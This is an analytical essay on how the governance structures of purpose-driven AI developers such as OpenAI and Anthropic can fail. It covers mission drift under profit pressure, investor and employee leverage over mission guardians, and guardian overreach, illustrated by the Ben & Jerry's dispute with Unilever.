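# How Purpose-Driven AI Companies Can Fail: A Framework for Assessing Their Governance

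## What purpose-driven AI companies are and what it means for one to fail

A purpose-driven company raises money from investors but has a legal structure that binds it to a stated public mission. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers of artificial intelligence, are both purpose-driven companies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a profit-making arm under the nonprofit's control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was started in 2021 by seven founders who all came from OpenAI. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit corporation whose charter names a public benefit that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' returns. Both companies have also given a say over who runs the business to people whom investors do not choose.

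In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public and ended its first day of trading with a market value of $1.75 trillion. Few PBCs have listed on a stock exchange, and those that have are far smaller, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). So there is little precedent for how such a company behaves once anyone can buy its shares, and lawyers disagree about what to expect.

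### Why the founders distrust the ordinary corporation

In an ordinary corporation the shareholders elect the directors, and the directors hire and oversee the managers. Shareholders who dislike a decision can vote the board out or sell to a bidder who will. This works fairly well when the people who pay for a product are also the people it might hurt. AI developers worry about harm to everyone else, which economists call a negative externality. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) sorts these harms by scale, from bad health advice to one user, through mass disinformation and job loss, up to weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that act against humanity.

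Suppose a two-month delay for further testing costs a developer $500 million in sales but prevents an expected $2 billion of harm, of which the developer would have borne $100 million through lawsuits and lost customers. The delay leaves the world $1.5 billion better off, even if every lost sale counts as a loss to society, but it leaves the shareholders, who elect the board, $400 million worse off. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, described the real version of this choice to TIME in 2024, saying that a company gains commercially from having the best model on the market early, while each extra week of testing makes its researchers more confident that a model is safe.

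Directors have more legal freedom than the example suggests. Under the business judgment rule, American courts do not second-guess decisions that directors make carefully and without a conflict of interest. A cautious board would therefore rarely lose in court, though shareholders might well vote its members out.

Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that founders who go further and appoint someone to stand up to investors hold three beliefs: the company should serve society as well as its own stakeholders, directors whom investors appoint cannot be trusted to do so, and some other group of people can. The third belief is the boldest, and it requires a guardian, meaning a person or body whom investors did not choose and who has legal power to protect the mission, such as a trustee or a nonprofit parent's director. Fried and Reiter call guardians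 "agents without principals" because they answer only to themselves.

### Who is involved and what they want

Investors want a return, but they differ in how much risk they will accept. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) points out that venture capitalists have a reason to favor gambles, because they spread money over many young companies hoping that one or two will pay for the rest. Shareholders in listed companies can sell within seconds of bad news, and managers see their displeasure in the share price.

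The large technology companies are harder to classify. Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon have invested billions in Anthropic. Such an investor may also supply the AI company with computing power and compete with it. It wants its stake to grow, but also a customer for its data centers and a share in the technology.

Employees of AI companies usually own shares too. Anthropic's 5,300 staff held an estimated $232 billion of equity at the time of the listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The political scientist Sarah Kreps told NPR that many of them joined because of the company's concern for safety, so the same engineer may want both a slower launch and a higher share price. A superstakeholder is an employee, supplier or partner whom the company cannot easily replace and who gains when its value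 rises. Unlike ordinary shareholders, superstakeholders can threaten to leave and take something essential with them.

Founders tend to want the mission to succeed, but they also want to get rich, or at least to stay in charge, and they often believe the mission's success depends on their staying in charge. Directors want to keep their seats and avoid being sued. Even directors elected by guardians may owe legal duties to stockholders, as Israel stressed about Anthropic's board.

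Guardians are supposed to pursue the company's mission. They often hold no shares, which removes one financial temptation, but they still have reputations, careers and causes of their own, and investors cannot vote them out for putting these ahead of the mission.

The public wants the benefits of AI without the disasters. It has no vote or seat on the board, and its members disagree with each other. Each month of delay harms a patient waiting for a drug that an AI system might help discover. For this reason, McDonnell and Rozenshtein count excessive caution among the risks of nonprofit control.

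### The main devices

A PBC charter changes what directors may take into account. Israel called the form "a flexibility, not a mandate". Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that it lets the company's board weigh effects on outsiders alongside stockholders' financial interests, for example when deciding whether to deploy a system. This gives directors more freedom and takes away some of shareholders' power to sue over lost profit. But shareholders still elect the board unless the company changes that separately, and outsiders gain no obvious way to enforce the mission.

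A nonprofit parent controls the profit-making company. The parent's directors typically choose their own successors, so they have the final say instead of investors. This structure addresses a funding problem, since a pure nonprofit cannot sell shares and OpenAI found that donations did not cover the cost of its research.

A trust can hold a special share, which carries control rights, such as electing directors, but little or no claim on profit. This shifts some control from ordinary shareholders to the trustees. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised Anthropic on its trust, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a group of experts with the power, over time, to elect a majority of the board. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves and have to work through the directors they elect (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). A company can also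 give voting shareholders back some of this power through a kill switch, a rule that lets a large majority of them remove the trustees or end their powers.

A founder supervoting share gives founders more votes than their financial stake would. Anthropic's carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, and a majority of the seven co-founders directs it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Such a share shifts power from outside shareholders to founders and protects the founders' judgment, so it benefits the mission only as long as the founders care about it.

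A profit cap limits how much investors can earn and gives any excess to the nonprofit for its mission, but it does not change anyone's voting power. OpenAI's investors accepted a cap of up to 100 times their investment. Microsoft had committed $13 billion, so its cap was $1.3 trillion, and *Amoral Drift* notes that OpenAI would have had to become one of the largest companies in the world before the cap cost Microsoft anything. An investor who has not reached the cap has the same reasons to push for profit as any other.

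Under foundation ownership, a foundation holds a company's controlling stake indefinitely. This is common in Denmark but rare in the United States, where tax rules discourage it. The foundation's board controls the company, so any outside shareholders cannot take it over. Fried and Reiter warn against treating the well-known examples as precedents for AI. Bosch, the German engineering group, has no outside investors who could come into conflict with its controlling body. Novo Nordisk, the Danish drugmaker, has outside investors, but its foundation's mission is largely compatible with their interests.

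### What counts as failure

Founders adopt these governance devices to protect a mission, so the devices should be judged by whether they protect it. Share price is a poor measure of that. A guardian who blocks a lucrative launch may cost investors billions while doing the job as designed. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders in its prospectus of decisions that "may conflict" with their financial interests, Reuters reported. A company's valuation can also soar when everyone there has stopped thinking about the mission.

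Fried and Reiter are mainly concerned with the risk to investors, but they accept that investors' losses alone do not show that an arrangement has failed. In their view, it has clearly failed once guardians harm investors and also set back the mission as the guardians themselves understand it. This test is useful because an observer can apply it without deciding what humanity needs. But it is narrow, because it misses the less obvious case in which investors do well while the mission suffers, and the case in which guardians achieve a foolish version of the mission.

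Good intentions are no better a measure. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. He may be sincere, but a company needs a governance structure in case its leaders change their minds, leave, or talk themselves into a bad decision under pressure.

A purpose-driven company can be said to fail if, when mission and profit conflict, its structure serves the mission no better than an ordinary corporation's would in the same position, or serves it worse. This can happen in at least six ways.

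| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Profit gradually takes precedence over the mission while the formal structure stays in place. | Over four years a company shortens its pre-launch testing from twelve weeks to one, in steps so small that no director objects. |
| Capture of the guardians | The guardians come to serve the people they ought to check. | A trustee who hopes for a job at the company's main cloud supplier helps to elect the director that the supplier prefers. |
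| Overreach | A guardian's intervention harms the company, the mission or both. | Guardians dismiss a chief executive over a disputed memo, and the safety team follows her to a rival that has no guardians. |
| Misfire | The power exists, but the trigger, meaning the event or type of decision that brings it into play, never occurs. | Trustees may veto any "new model", so managers release every upgrade as a new version of the old one. |
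| Removal of the structure | People with enough votes or leverage abolish the guardians' powers. | After two bad quarters, shareholders use the kill switch and cancel the trust's special share. |
| Irrelevance | The structure holds and the company restrains itself, but outcomes do not change. | A company withholds a model that can help design pathogens, and a competitor releases an equally capable one three weeks later. |

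Real cases will often belong in more than one row. Capture can easily lead to drift, and a clumsy intervention may give shareholders the excuse they wanted to remove the guardians. The distinctions still matter because observers have to look for each failure in a different place. Drift shows up only across a run of decisions, since each decision looks defensible alone. A misfire leaves almost no trace, since guardians who never acted because their trigger was badly drafted look just like guardians who never acted because nothing went wrong. To detect irrelevance, observers have to watch the company's rivals too and estimate displacement, the share of the company's restraint that rivals undo by doing what it declined to do. McDonnell and Rozenshtein worry that caution at one developer achieves nothing against an existential risk if its peers rush ahead.

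The repairs also conflict. A kill switch limits the damage reckless guardians can do, but Fried and Reiter concede that it also makes timid guardians more likely. An assessment should therefore consider both risks, not only how strong the guardians are.

### The trouble with an open-ended mission

To apply the definition, someone has to be able to tell whether a decision served the mission. Nobody can put a figure on a company's benefit to humanity the way accountants can put one on its profit every quarter.

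Anthropic's charter shows how changing a few words can alter a company's stated purpose. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) compared versions of the charter that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the State of Delaware. The 2021 version committed the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 uses "the long term benefit of humanity" instead.

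The first wording is vague, but it includes three areas in which an observer could look for improvement. The second leaves these out and adds a distant time horizon, which can justify nearly any choice made today. Managers can hold a model back because a disaster would spoil the long term, or release it because the revenue keeps the company at the front of the field, where it can influence how the technology develops. Daniel Colson, who directs the AI Policy Institute, a research group, described similar reasoning for keeping up at Anthropic. He told TIME that the company's overwhelming priority was to stay at the frontier, on the theory that good safety research requires world-leading models to study.

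The rewording may itself be a small case of drift, since it removed the closest thing the text had to a checklist. It may also be the opposite, since the new phrase shifts the emphasis to the long-run dangers that worried the founders and away from technological improvement, which any software company could claim to deliver. The old and new wording alone do not show which reading is right. If outsiders cannot classify a change in the mission's wording, they will have more trouble classifying a change in how managers apply it.

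Vagueness also causes problems inside the company. Fried and Reiter observe that because the goal is open-ended, a company cannot design incentives to reward guardians for reaching it the way it can reward managers for raising profit. Guardians can then rely only on their own interpretation of the mission, and in a dispute both sides can sincerely claim to be defending it.

Observers tend to rely on things they can count, such as weeks of testing or the number of published safety reports. These measure effort, and a company can produce plenty of both while its products do harm. More specific charters would help somewhat, but their terms can become outdated. A charter that listed specific safety tests in 2021 would now bind directors to tests for systems that are no longer used.

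### Bad outcomes and bad structures

Even if a company's mission were perfectly precise, luck would make it hard to judge the company's structure by its results. For example, a developer with a sound structure might have a 5% chance of a serious accident each year, and one with a weak structure a 10% chance. Over five years, the sound company would have about a 23% chance of at least one accident, and the weak one would have a 59% chance of none. If an observer who didn't know which company was which learned that a particular one had had an accident in that time, they should think it about 64% likely to be the weak one. The accident is some evidence of a weak structure, but far from proof, even though that structure doubles the annual risk.

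The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies Fried and Reiter know of that have combined investors, guardians able to override them and a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests. Luck would average out across hundreds of companies, but three are too few for that. Fried and Reiter find the record of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI alarming, but they do not claim that such guardians will always do damage.

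With so few cases, an observer learns more from how people reached a decision than from how it turned out. The questions to ask are what the guardians knew at the time, whether they could have acted on it, and what the company would have given up if they had. The last question matters most when the outcome is good. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model with a strong ability to find and exploit software flaws. Stavros Gadinis, a law scholar at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped the company hold the model back for several months. He added that the company had felt it was "leading the pack" at the time. A company in the lead loses little by waiting, so the episode is weak evidence of what the same trustees would do if the company were behind.

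## The view that profit wears the mission down

On this view, a purpose-driven company can lose its mission without anyone deciding to give it up. Investors, staff and suppliers each push for a little more revenue or a slightly earlier launch, and the people who should resist have reasons to give way. According to ProMarket (2025), Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita concluded that no corporate governance mechanism can keep a company from straying from its stated social purpose.

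The argument was first about listed companies and the pressure for profit from their shareholders. Legal scholars have since extended it to private AI companies, where they think most of that pressure comes from staff and suppliers.

### Why shareholders who dislike harm sell to a bidder who will cause it

The economists Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, named this process "amoral drift". They were answering Milton Friedman's 1970 argument that executives should make as much money as they can within the law and ethical custom. Hart and Zingales think he was right about charity. If a company can give $1 million to a hospital, its shareholders can give the money just as well out of a larger dividend. But shareholders who worry about mass shootings cannot undo the sale of high-capacity magazines as cheaply as a store can stop selling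 them. Releasing a dangerous AI model seems more like selling the magazines than donating to the hospital, because shareholders cannot use their dividends to take the model back.

The shareholders in their model have a limited conscience. They will happily pay full price for shares in a tobacco company, but when they feel responsible for a harmful decision they give some weight to the harm. The weight, written λ, runs from 0 for someone who cares only about money to 1 for someone who counts a dollar of harm to strangers like a dollar of her own. Each shareholder feels responsible for harm in proportion to her stake, so she votes for the clean plan if

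clean profit > harmful profit − λ × harm.

Suppose a company has a million shares, each worth $100 under its present, harmless business. Another plan would raise profit by $20 million but cause $50 million of harm to outsiders, a net loss of $30 million. Every shareholder has a λ of one half. Per share, the plan brings $20 of profit and $50 of harm, which each shareholder counts as $25, so she votes no. Hart and Zingales assume that she votes as if her vote will be decisive, since that is the only case in which it matters. Anyone whose λ exceeds 0.4 (20 divided by 50) rejects the plan.

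Now a bidder who cares only about money offers $110 a share to anyone who sells, whatever the other shareholders do. He announces that if he gets more than half the shares, he will force out the remaining holders at $105.

| What the shareholder expects | If she sells | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The bid fails | She gets $110 and can buy back in at $100 | She has a share worth $100 |
| The bid succeeds | She gets $110 | She gets $105 |

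Selling pays better in both cases. Her concern about the harm hardly affects her choice, because her own sale will almost never decide whether the bid succeeds. If the chance of that is one in ten thousand, the $25 that made her vote against the plan counts for only a quarter of a cent when she decides whether to sell. Everyone else reasons the same way, so the bidder gets the company, carries out the plan and makes $10 on each share he bought. The shareholders would have rejected the bid in a vote, since it offers them an extra $10 a share but does harm that they count as $25. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that a board that sees this coming may adopt the harmful plan itself to stay in charge.

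In the model, nobody buys harmful companies to clean them up, not even a rich person with a conscience. She would have to pay $120 a share for a company worth $100 a share once it was clean, and she would feel no satisfaction afterwards to make up for the $20 million she had lost. Everyone who wants the company cleaned up would prefer that someone else pay for it. Takeovers therefore only push companies toward harm.

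This result depends on how people feel about harm they did not cause, and Hart and Zingales consider two other assumptions. If a shareholder also feels guilty about harm she fails to prevent, in proportion to her stake, she will launch a rescue when her guilt outweighs the $20 million loss. In the example, she would already need to own more than 80% of the company, so the drift would mostly still occur. It would not occur if shareholders followed Kant's rule and acted only as they would want everyone to act. They would refuse to sell, because $10 does not make up for $25 of harm, and the bid would fail. But this assumption is demanding, since it implies that people would also never shirk at work or sell an overpriced car.

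Competition can make shareholders more willing to do the right thing by reducing the profit they would give up, an effect that the usual talk of a race overlooks. Suppose the company can make a million units at $60 each with the harmful method or $80 each with the clean one. At a price of $100, choosing the clean method costs shareholders $20 million in profit. If rivals drive the price down to $70, the clean method loses money and the harmful one earns only $10 million. Shareholders then have less to lose by rejecting the harmful method, and anyone with a λ above 0.2 votes to reject it, but the company must then close. Hart and Zingales concede that they left out managers and workers, who may care a great deal about the company's survival. The later literature on AI companies starts with those people.

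### What a founder can do about it

Hart and Zingales say that the takeover market in their example is "a thing of the past in the United States". Delaware's courts have made it hard for a bidder to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price than the others were offered. If both prices are $110, a shareholder who expects the bid to succeed gains nothing by selling, and even a weak sense of responsibility may stop her from doing so. Most boards can also adopt a poison pill, a defense that makes a hostile purchase so expensive that the bidder has to win a shareholder vote first. Activist investors, who buy a small stake and campaign for change, need other shareholders' votes too.

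Many directors and fund managers believe they have a legal duty to make as much money as possible for shareholders. Hart and Zingales think they are wrong, but the belief affects how people vote. By their figures, institutions held 60% of publicly traded shares and households held 27%. A pension fund may therefore vote for a plan that most of its savers would have rejected.

Hart and Zingales consider several remedies for a founder who wants her company to stay clean after she has sold it. She can stagger the board's terms so that shareholders can replace only some of the directors each year, or keep a class of shares with extra votes. She can also write the clean policy into the charter, but no charter can foresee every decision. A broader mission statement avoids that problem but is hard to enforce, because courts rarely second-guess directors and would find loyalty to a mission harder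 to judge than loyalty to profit. For this reason, Hart and Zingales doubt that benefit corporations, the family of company forms that includes the PBC, will achieve much. Lawfare has published a harsher version of this doubt, that such a company can use the public as a pretext while it pursues profit, and that its statements of purpose and disclosures will do little to restrain it.

The founder can also appoint a board of like-minded people who choose their own successors. Such a board is similar to guardians, and Hart and Zingales think it works well in charities, which mostly decide how to give money away. A business also has to be efficient, and a board that nobody can remove may protect incompetent managers. A foundation that owns a large block of shares, as at the brewer Carlsberg, strikes them as an interesting combination.

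They would rather have the board put major policy questions to a shareholder vote. In the example, the clean plan wins if the median shareholder's λ is above 0.4. Unlike a takeover, a vote can go either way, so it does not inherently favor harm. But the founder has to trust that whoever buys the shares will think roughly as she does.

AI companies with guardians take decisions away from shareholders, which is nearly the opposite of asking them to vote their conscience. A kill switch gives shareholders back one vote, on whether the guardians should keep their powers. This brings back some of the old problem, because an investor who wants the guardians gone can first buy shares from people who would have voted to keep them, and none of those sellers has any reason to think that her own sale matters.

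### Directors' pay and appointment

Directors may lean toward profit even when no one is trying to buy the company. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita argue in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020) that directors who are free to consider other stakeholders will seldom do so at shareholders' expense. Shareholders elect them, and much of what directors and chief executives earn depends on the share price. A director with $2 million in stock who turns down a plan that would lift the price by 20% gives up $400,000 and is paid nothing for the harm she prevents.

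William Savitt and Aneil Kovvali defended stakeholder governance in *On the Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2021), arguing that boards can take the interests of workers and communities seriously and that a director's financial interests alone don't predict her decisions. That seems right about some directors, but it is a weak defense for a company whose products might kill people.

Bebchuk and Tallarita's argument only partly applies to companies with guardians. A director elected by trustees does not need investors' votes to keep her seat, but if the company pays her in shares, she still gets richer when the share price rises. An outsider judging her independence should therefore look at her pay as well as who appointed her.

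### Pressure from people the company cannot replace

*Amoral Drift* accepts that founders have reason to fear the profit motive but argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people. Both companies weakened their shareholders' power, but they also created superstakeholders by giving shares to staff and suppliers who could do far more damage than a dissatisfied shareholder.

A young company cannot match the cash salaries of a large one, and banks will not lend much to a business that may fail, so it has little choice but to offer people a share of its future value. This changes what they want. An engineer on a plain salary gains little from a risky launch that succeeds and may lose her job over one that fails. If she holds $2 million in shares, a launch with an even chance of doubling or halving the company's value gains her $500,000 on average. She also has little reason to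 fear unemployment, because another AI company will probably hire her within weeks.

In February 2024 OpenAI arranged for its staff to sell shares to Thrive Capital, an investment firm, at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Staff had few chances to sell their shares, so a dispute that delayed the next sale could cost each of them a lot of money. This put pressure on OpenAI's board in 2023, when nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless it reinstated the chief executive it had dismissed.

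The threat to leave is strongest when a whole team makes it together and a rival is ready to hire them all, but a founder can make it alone. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, notes that venture capitalists often choose a young company for its founders and may regard it as an "empty shell" without them. In that case, the founder has power over the guardians that the charter doesn't grant.

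AI companies constantly need computing power that cloud suppliers control. Much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reportedly took the form of computing credits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once told an interviewer that if Microsoft cut the company off from its servers, OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed". A supplier with that much power may influence a company without ever threatening to cut it off. As Weiss points out, a profit cap doesn't reduce such an investor's desire for cloud customers and early access to new models, because the cap doesn't cover the money it makes from them.

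Investors can also exert influence less visibly, by releasing money in stages. A venture capitalist who expects a company to need $1 billion may provide $200 million and decide about the rest later. Her leverage grows as the cash runs down. If she declines to invest again, others will suspect that she knows of a problem, so the company cannot easily replace her. If a developer has $600 million in the bank and spends $100 million a month, an extra three months of safety testing would use up half the time it has left to find new money, so its investors can ask for an earlier launch without having to use their votes.

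OpenAI's 2025 restructuring is an example of financial pressure on a company's structure. A commentator told Northeastern Global News (2025) that OpenAI had an incentive to reorganize to take full advantage of an investment from SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate. The new arrangement removed the cap on investors' profits. OpenAI had also wanted to reduce its nonprofit to a minority stake, but it dropped that plan after a public backlash, and the nonprofit kept control. In an abstract on LexBlog, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues that OpenAI became a public benefit corporation to make profit respectable, though he accepts that the resulting structure creates "real friction". The removal of the cap supports the view that profit wears the mission down, but the nonprofit's continued control suggests that this drift can stop, at least for a time, if enough outsiders are watching.

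### How a sincere guardian gives way

This can happen without a corrupt guardian, as an example from Weiss shows. A company has one product, whose release would bring society a net benefit of V. Adding a safety feature would raise that benefit by 10 but lower profit somewhat. The guardian cares only about society. The company's sole investor, who cares only about money, threatens to shut the company down unless it releases the product immediately, without the feature. A shutdown would bring society a benefit of 0.

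| Benefit without the feature | Benefit with it | What the guardian would do if left alone | What the guardian does under threat | Loss to society from the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Release nothing | Release nothing | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature, then release | Let the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature, then release | Release without the feature | 10 |

The threat does the most damage when the product is good. A guardian who believes the company does a lot of good will accept a lot of risk to keep it in business, and the investor can take advantage of that belief. Weiss observes that only a "fundamentalist" who wanted to minimize risk above all else could ignore the threat, and such a person would deprive the public of useful products. He concludes that anyone assessing an AI company should ask who is most indispensable to it, as well as who holds the votes.

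The same table shows a limit on drift when the guardian is compared with an ordinary corporation that releases the product in every case because it is profitable. In the bottom row, the two do exactly the same thing, so the structure has failed by the definition adopted earlier. But the corporation would do 15 of harm in the top row and 5 in the middle row, which the guardian prevents. A sincere guardian bargains away safety features but still refuses to release anything she thinks does more harm than good. For the company to behave like any other, something else has to happen, such as the guardian starting to overestimate the product's benefits or someone replacing her.

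This is a reason to doubt the broader claim in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026) that companies combining profit incentives with nonprofit oversight have the limitations of both forms and the strengths of neither. Fried and Reiter also see a tension "hard-wired" into these companies, but they worry more about what it leads guardians to do.

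Weiss's example also assumes that the investor would carry out her threat. Suppose her stake would be worth $100 million after an immediate launch, $90 million after a launch with the safety feature, and nothing if the company closed. If the guardian refused to give in, she would have to lose $90 million to punish a loss of $10 million. She might do it to show the other companies she invests in that her threats are serious, but many investors would accept the $10 million loss. The threat is more believable from a supplier who can quickly sell the same computing power to someone else, or from an engineer with another job offer. On this point, the superstakeholder argument is stronger than the argument about staged funding.

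### Paying people differently

If shares make staff and suppliers want the wrong things, a company could attach conditions to the shares. *Amoral Drift* considers awards that pay out more stock after three years if the company meets its safety goals and less if it has accidents. A board that is itself drifting from the mission would be a poor judge of whether the company has met those goals, so the chapter suggests using an outside referee, such as Anthropic's trust, instead. Similar pay schemes for environmental and social goals have been discouraging. Badawi and Bartlett, whom the chapter cites, found that companies set the goals so low that executives nearly always reach them.

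Timing is harder to fix. Some failures, such as biased answers or copyright violations, are discovered quickly, but a researcher may contribute today to a system that does serious damage in fifteen years. Hardly anyone would take a job that withheld most of their pay for that long.

A company could also borrow from people who share its mission and use the cash to pay everyone else, so that fewer of them need shares. Legal scholars have designed a bond that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and a cheap loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Under either arrangement, employees who press for a dangerous launch would risk reducing the value of their own stakes. *Amoral Drift* points out that few lenders who share the mission have the billions that an AI company needs.

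### Where the argument is weakest

The takeover part of the theory fits today's AI companies badly. In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI, and Altman rejected the offer at once. The group could not appeal directly to many small shareholders, as the bidder in Hart and Zingales's example does, because a nonprofit controlled the company. Anthropic has had many small shareholders since its listing, but a bidder who bought all the ordinary shares would still face the trust's directors and the founders' majority vote. These structures appear to prevent mission drift through takeovers fairly well.

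Shareholders are also less focused on profit than the simplest version of the theory assumes. In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales report a dramatic rise in shareholder campaigns on environmental and social issues, including some campaigns that might lower the value of the companies they target. *Amoral Drift* notes a strong political backlash against such causes since then, so it would be rash to count on shareholders to defend a mission.

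A company with plenty of cash depends less on its investors' next payment, and a sought-after AI company can even dictate terms. Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026) describes how founders with enough leverage are cutting back investors' vetoes, for example by letting investors block a sale only if it would return less than a set multiple of their money. For the most successful companies, this weakens the argument about staged finance. But it helps the mission only if the founders care about the mission, because the power investors lose goes to founders rather than guardians. Cash also does not free a company from its cloud supplier, because building data centers takes time.

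The most interesting doubt about the superstakeholder argument concerns staff. The argument depends on employees wanting their shares to rise, but many of Anthropic's employees joined because they worried about safety. By the time of the listing, they also held an average of about $44 million in shares each, and people that rich can afford to give up more money for a cause. They can also threaten to leave over a reckless launch, and they are as hard to replace as colleagues who threaten to leave over a delay.

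Employees who care about safety will probably have less influence than colleagues who want the money, for two reasons. People who want a higher share price want roughly the same thing, so they can act together quickly, while people who want safety may disagree about whether a given model is safe enough. Safety-minded employees also tend to leave in small groups, as Anthropic's seven founders did when they left OpenAI, and each departure removes someone who would have objected to the next decision. Over several years, a company could lose most of its internal critics without dismissing any of them. The staff's concern for the mission may therefore slow drift only until the worried people leave.

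### What would count against drift

Supporters of this theory can make it fit whatever a company does. If the company delays a launch, they can say the delay must have cost little money, and if it goes ahead, they can say it put profit first. To avoid this, they should commit to a prediction in advance. The natural one is that a company will give up less for its mission as commercial pressure on it grows.

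Comparing what a company gave up in similar decisions at different times is a better test of this theory than looking at small changes in wording. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management, noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. That fits the theory, but like the rewording of Anthropic's charter, it does not show whether managers decide anything differently.

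Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue delays a launch by eight weeks, at a cost of $10 million a week. Four years later, its revenue is $40 billion and it delays another launch by two weeks, at $200 million a week. The cost of delay has risen from $80 million to $400 million but has fallen from 4% to 1% of annual revenue. The share is the better measure of drift because drift is about priorities. Still, the company may have found ways to do eight weeks of testing in two, so an observer would also need to know what the tests covered and how many problems turned up after launch.

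A company that held to its usual standard after a rival had launched, and while its own funding round was still open, would be evidence against drift. The pauses in training that AI companies announced in 2026 count as such evidence only to the extent that they were expensive for companies under pressure. Other evidence would be guardians who refused a demand from their main cloud supplier and kept both their posts and their computing power, or staff with large shareholdings who threatened to leave unless the company delayed a profitable model. One such case could be due to luck or an unusually stubborn trustee, but several, at companies that were short of money and behind their rivals, would be very hard to reconcile with the claim that the pursuit of profit always overrides the mission in the end.

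## The view that mission guardians do too much

Fried and Reiter think scholars have neglected the danger that guardians will use their power and make things worse. People who worry about drift expect guardians to be too weak, and Fried and Reiter agree that guardians may do too little. They use the term "double trouble" for the worst result, in which guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. The company would then have been better off without guardians.

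### Why nobody corrects a guardian's mistakes

Investors can replace an ordinary director, and her shares gain value when the company does well. A guardian usually has neither incentive. She may owe legal duties to the company, but Fried and Reiter find that at Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic these duties let guardians put the mission ahead of profit. The company also can't pay her for results, because its mission is open-ended.

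Mission guardians face few personal consequences for their decisions, so they can do too much as well as too little. Critics usually conclude that they will give in, since nothing rewards them for holding out. But suppose a company's guardians are considering a step that they think has a 30% chance of making its products much safer and a 70% chance of ruining it. A director with $2 million in shares would expect to lose $1.4 million. A guardian without shares can ignore the money and think only about the mission, as the founders intended. But she also loses little if she has badly misjudged the odds and the real chance of success is 3%. Guardians who make such errors about the mission can stay and choose their own successors, whereas investors would soon replace a board that made similar errors about profit.

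Fried and Reiter call guardians "fully insulated" when investors cannot remove them, as at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. They regard Anthropic's trustees as only partly insulated because the company's stockholders have a kill switch.

### Why harm to investors is not enough

Founders who appoint guardians expect them to cost investors money sometimes. Guardians might, for example, block a product worth $3 billion in profit because criminals could use it. If nobody else sells anything similar, the mission benefits as the guardians intended. If the engineers take the idea to a rival that sells it with fewer safeguards, criminals get a more dangerous tool. Investors lose $3 billion in both cases, so an observer can't judge from the loss whether the arrangement worked.

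This is why Fried and Reiter's test of clear failure also requires harm to the mission as the guardians saw it. To apply the test, an observer needs to know what would have happened if the guardians had done nothing, which is fairly clear for Ben & Jerry's but much less so for OpenAI.

### Ben & Jerry's

Unilever, a large consumer-goods group, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To close the deal, it agreed to a board on which independent directors held nine of the eleven seats. They chose their own successors, and only a majority of them could remove an independent director. Unilever filled the other two seats and appointed the chief executive, who ran the company's finances and operations.

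The independent directors were primarily responsible for the company's "historical social mission" and the integrity of its brand. They could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way that a majority of the board reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. They also oversaw charitable giving. For two decades, the directors and Unilever kept their quarrels private, although the directors sometimes considered suing. The directors say they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a plant in Vermont.

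In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's directors decided, over Unilever's objections, to end sales in the territories that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. The company told its Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, that it would not renew his license when it expired at the end of 2022. Israeli law bars a company that sells in some places from refusing to sell in others, so leaving the territories in practice meant leaving Israel. The chief executive added to the announcement a promise that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the directors publicly disowned the announcement the same day.

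At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of the company's stock. Zinger sued in the United States, and others brought class actions in Israel. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, and its chief executive announced in 2022 that he would retire.

It is hard to say how much of this the directors caused. As Fried and Reiter acknowledge, Unilever published disappointing results around the time of the announcement, and the news story they cite for the fall in Unilever's share price attributes it to rising commodity costs. The story they cite for the chief executive's departure mentions a debacle involving the drugmaker GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. That investor had also advised the chief executive to end the boycott, so the dispute may have contributed to his departure.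 The lawsuits and state divestments are much easier to trace to the directors' decision than the $10 billion is.

It is clearer that the directors got the opposite of what they wanted. They had aimed to stop sales of the ice cream in Israel and the territories, and Zinger had needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew his license. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him all the rights he needed to sell there for as long as he wished, so the directors lost the one power they could have used to stop the sales.

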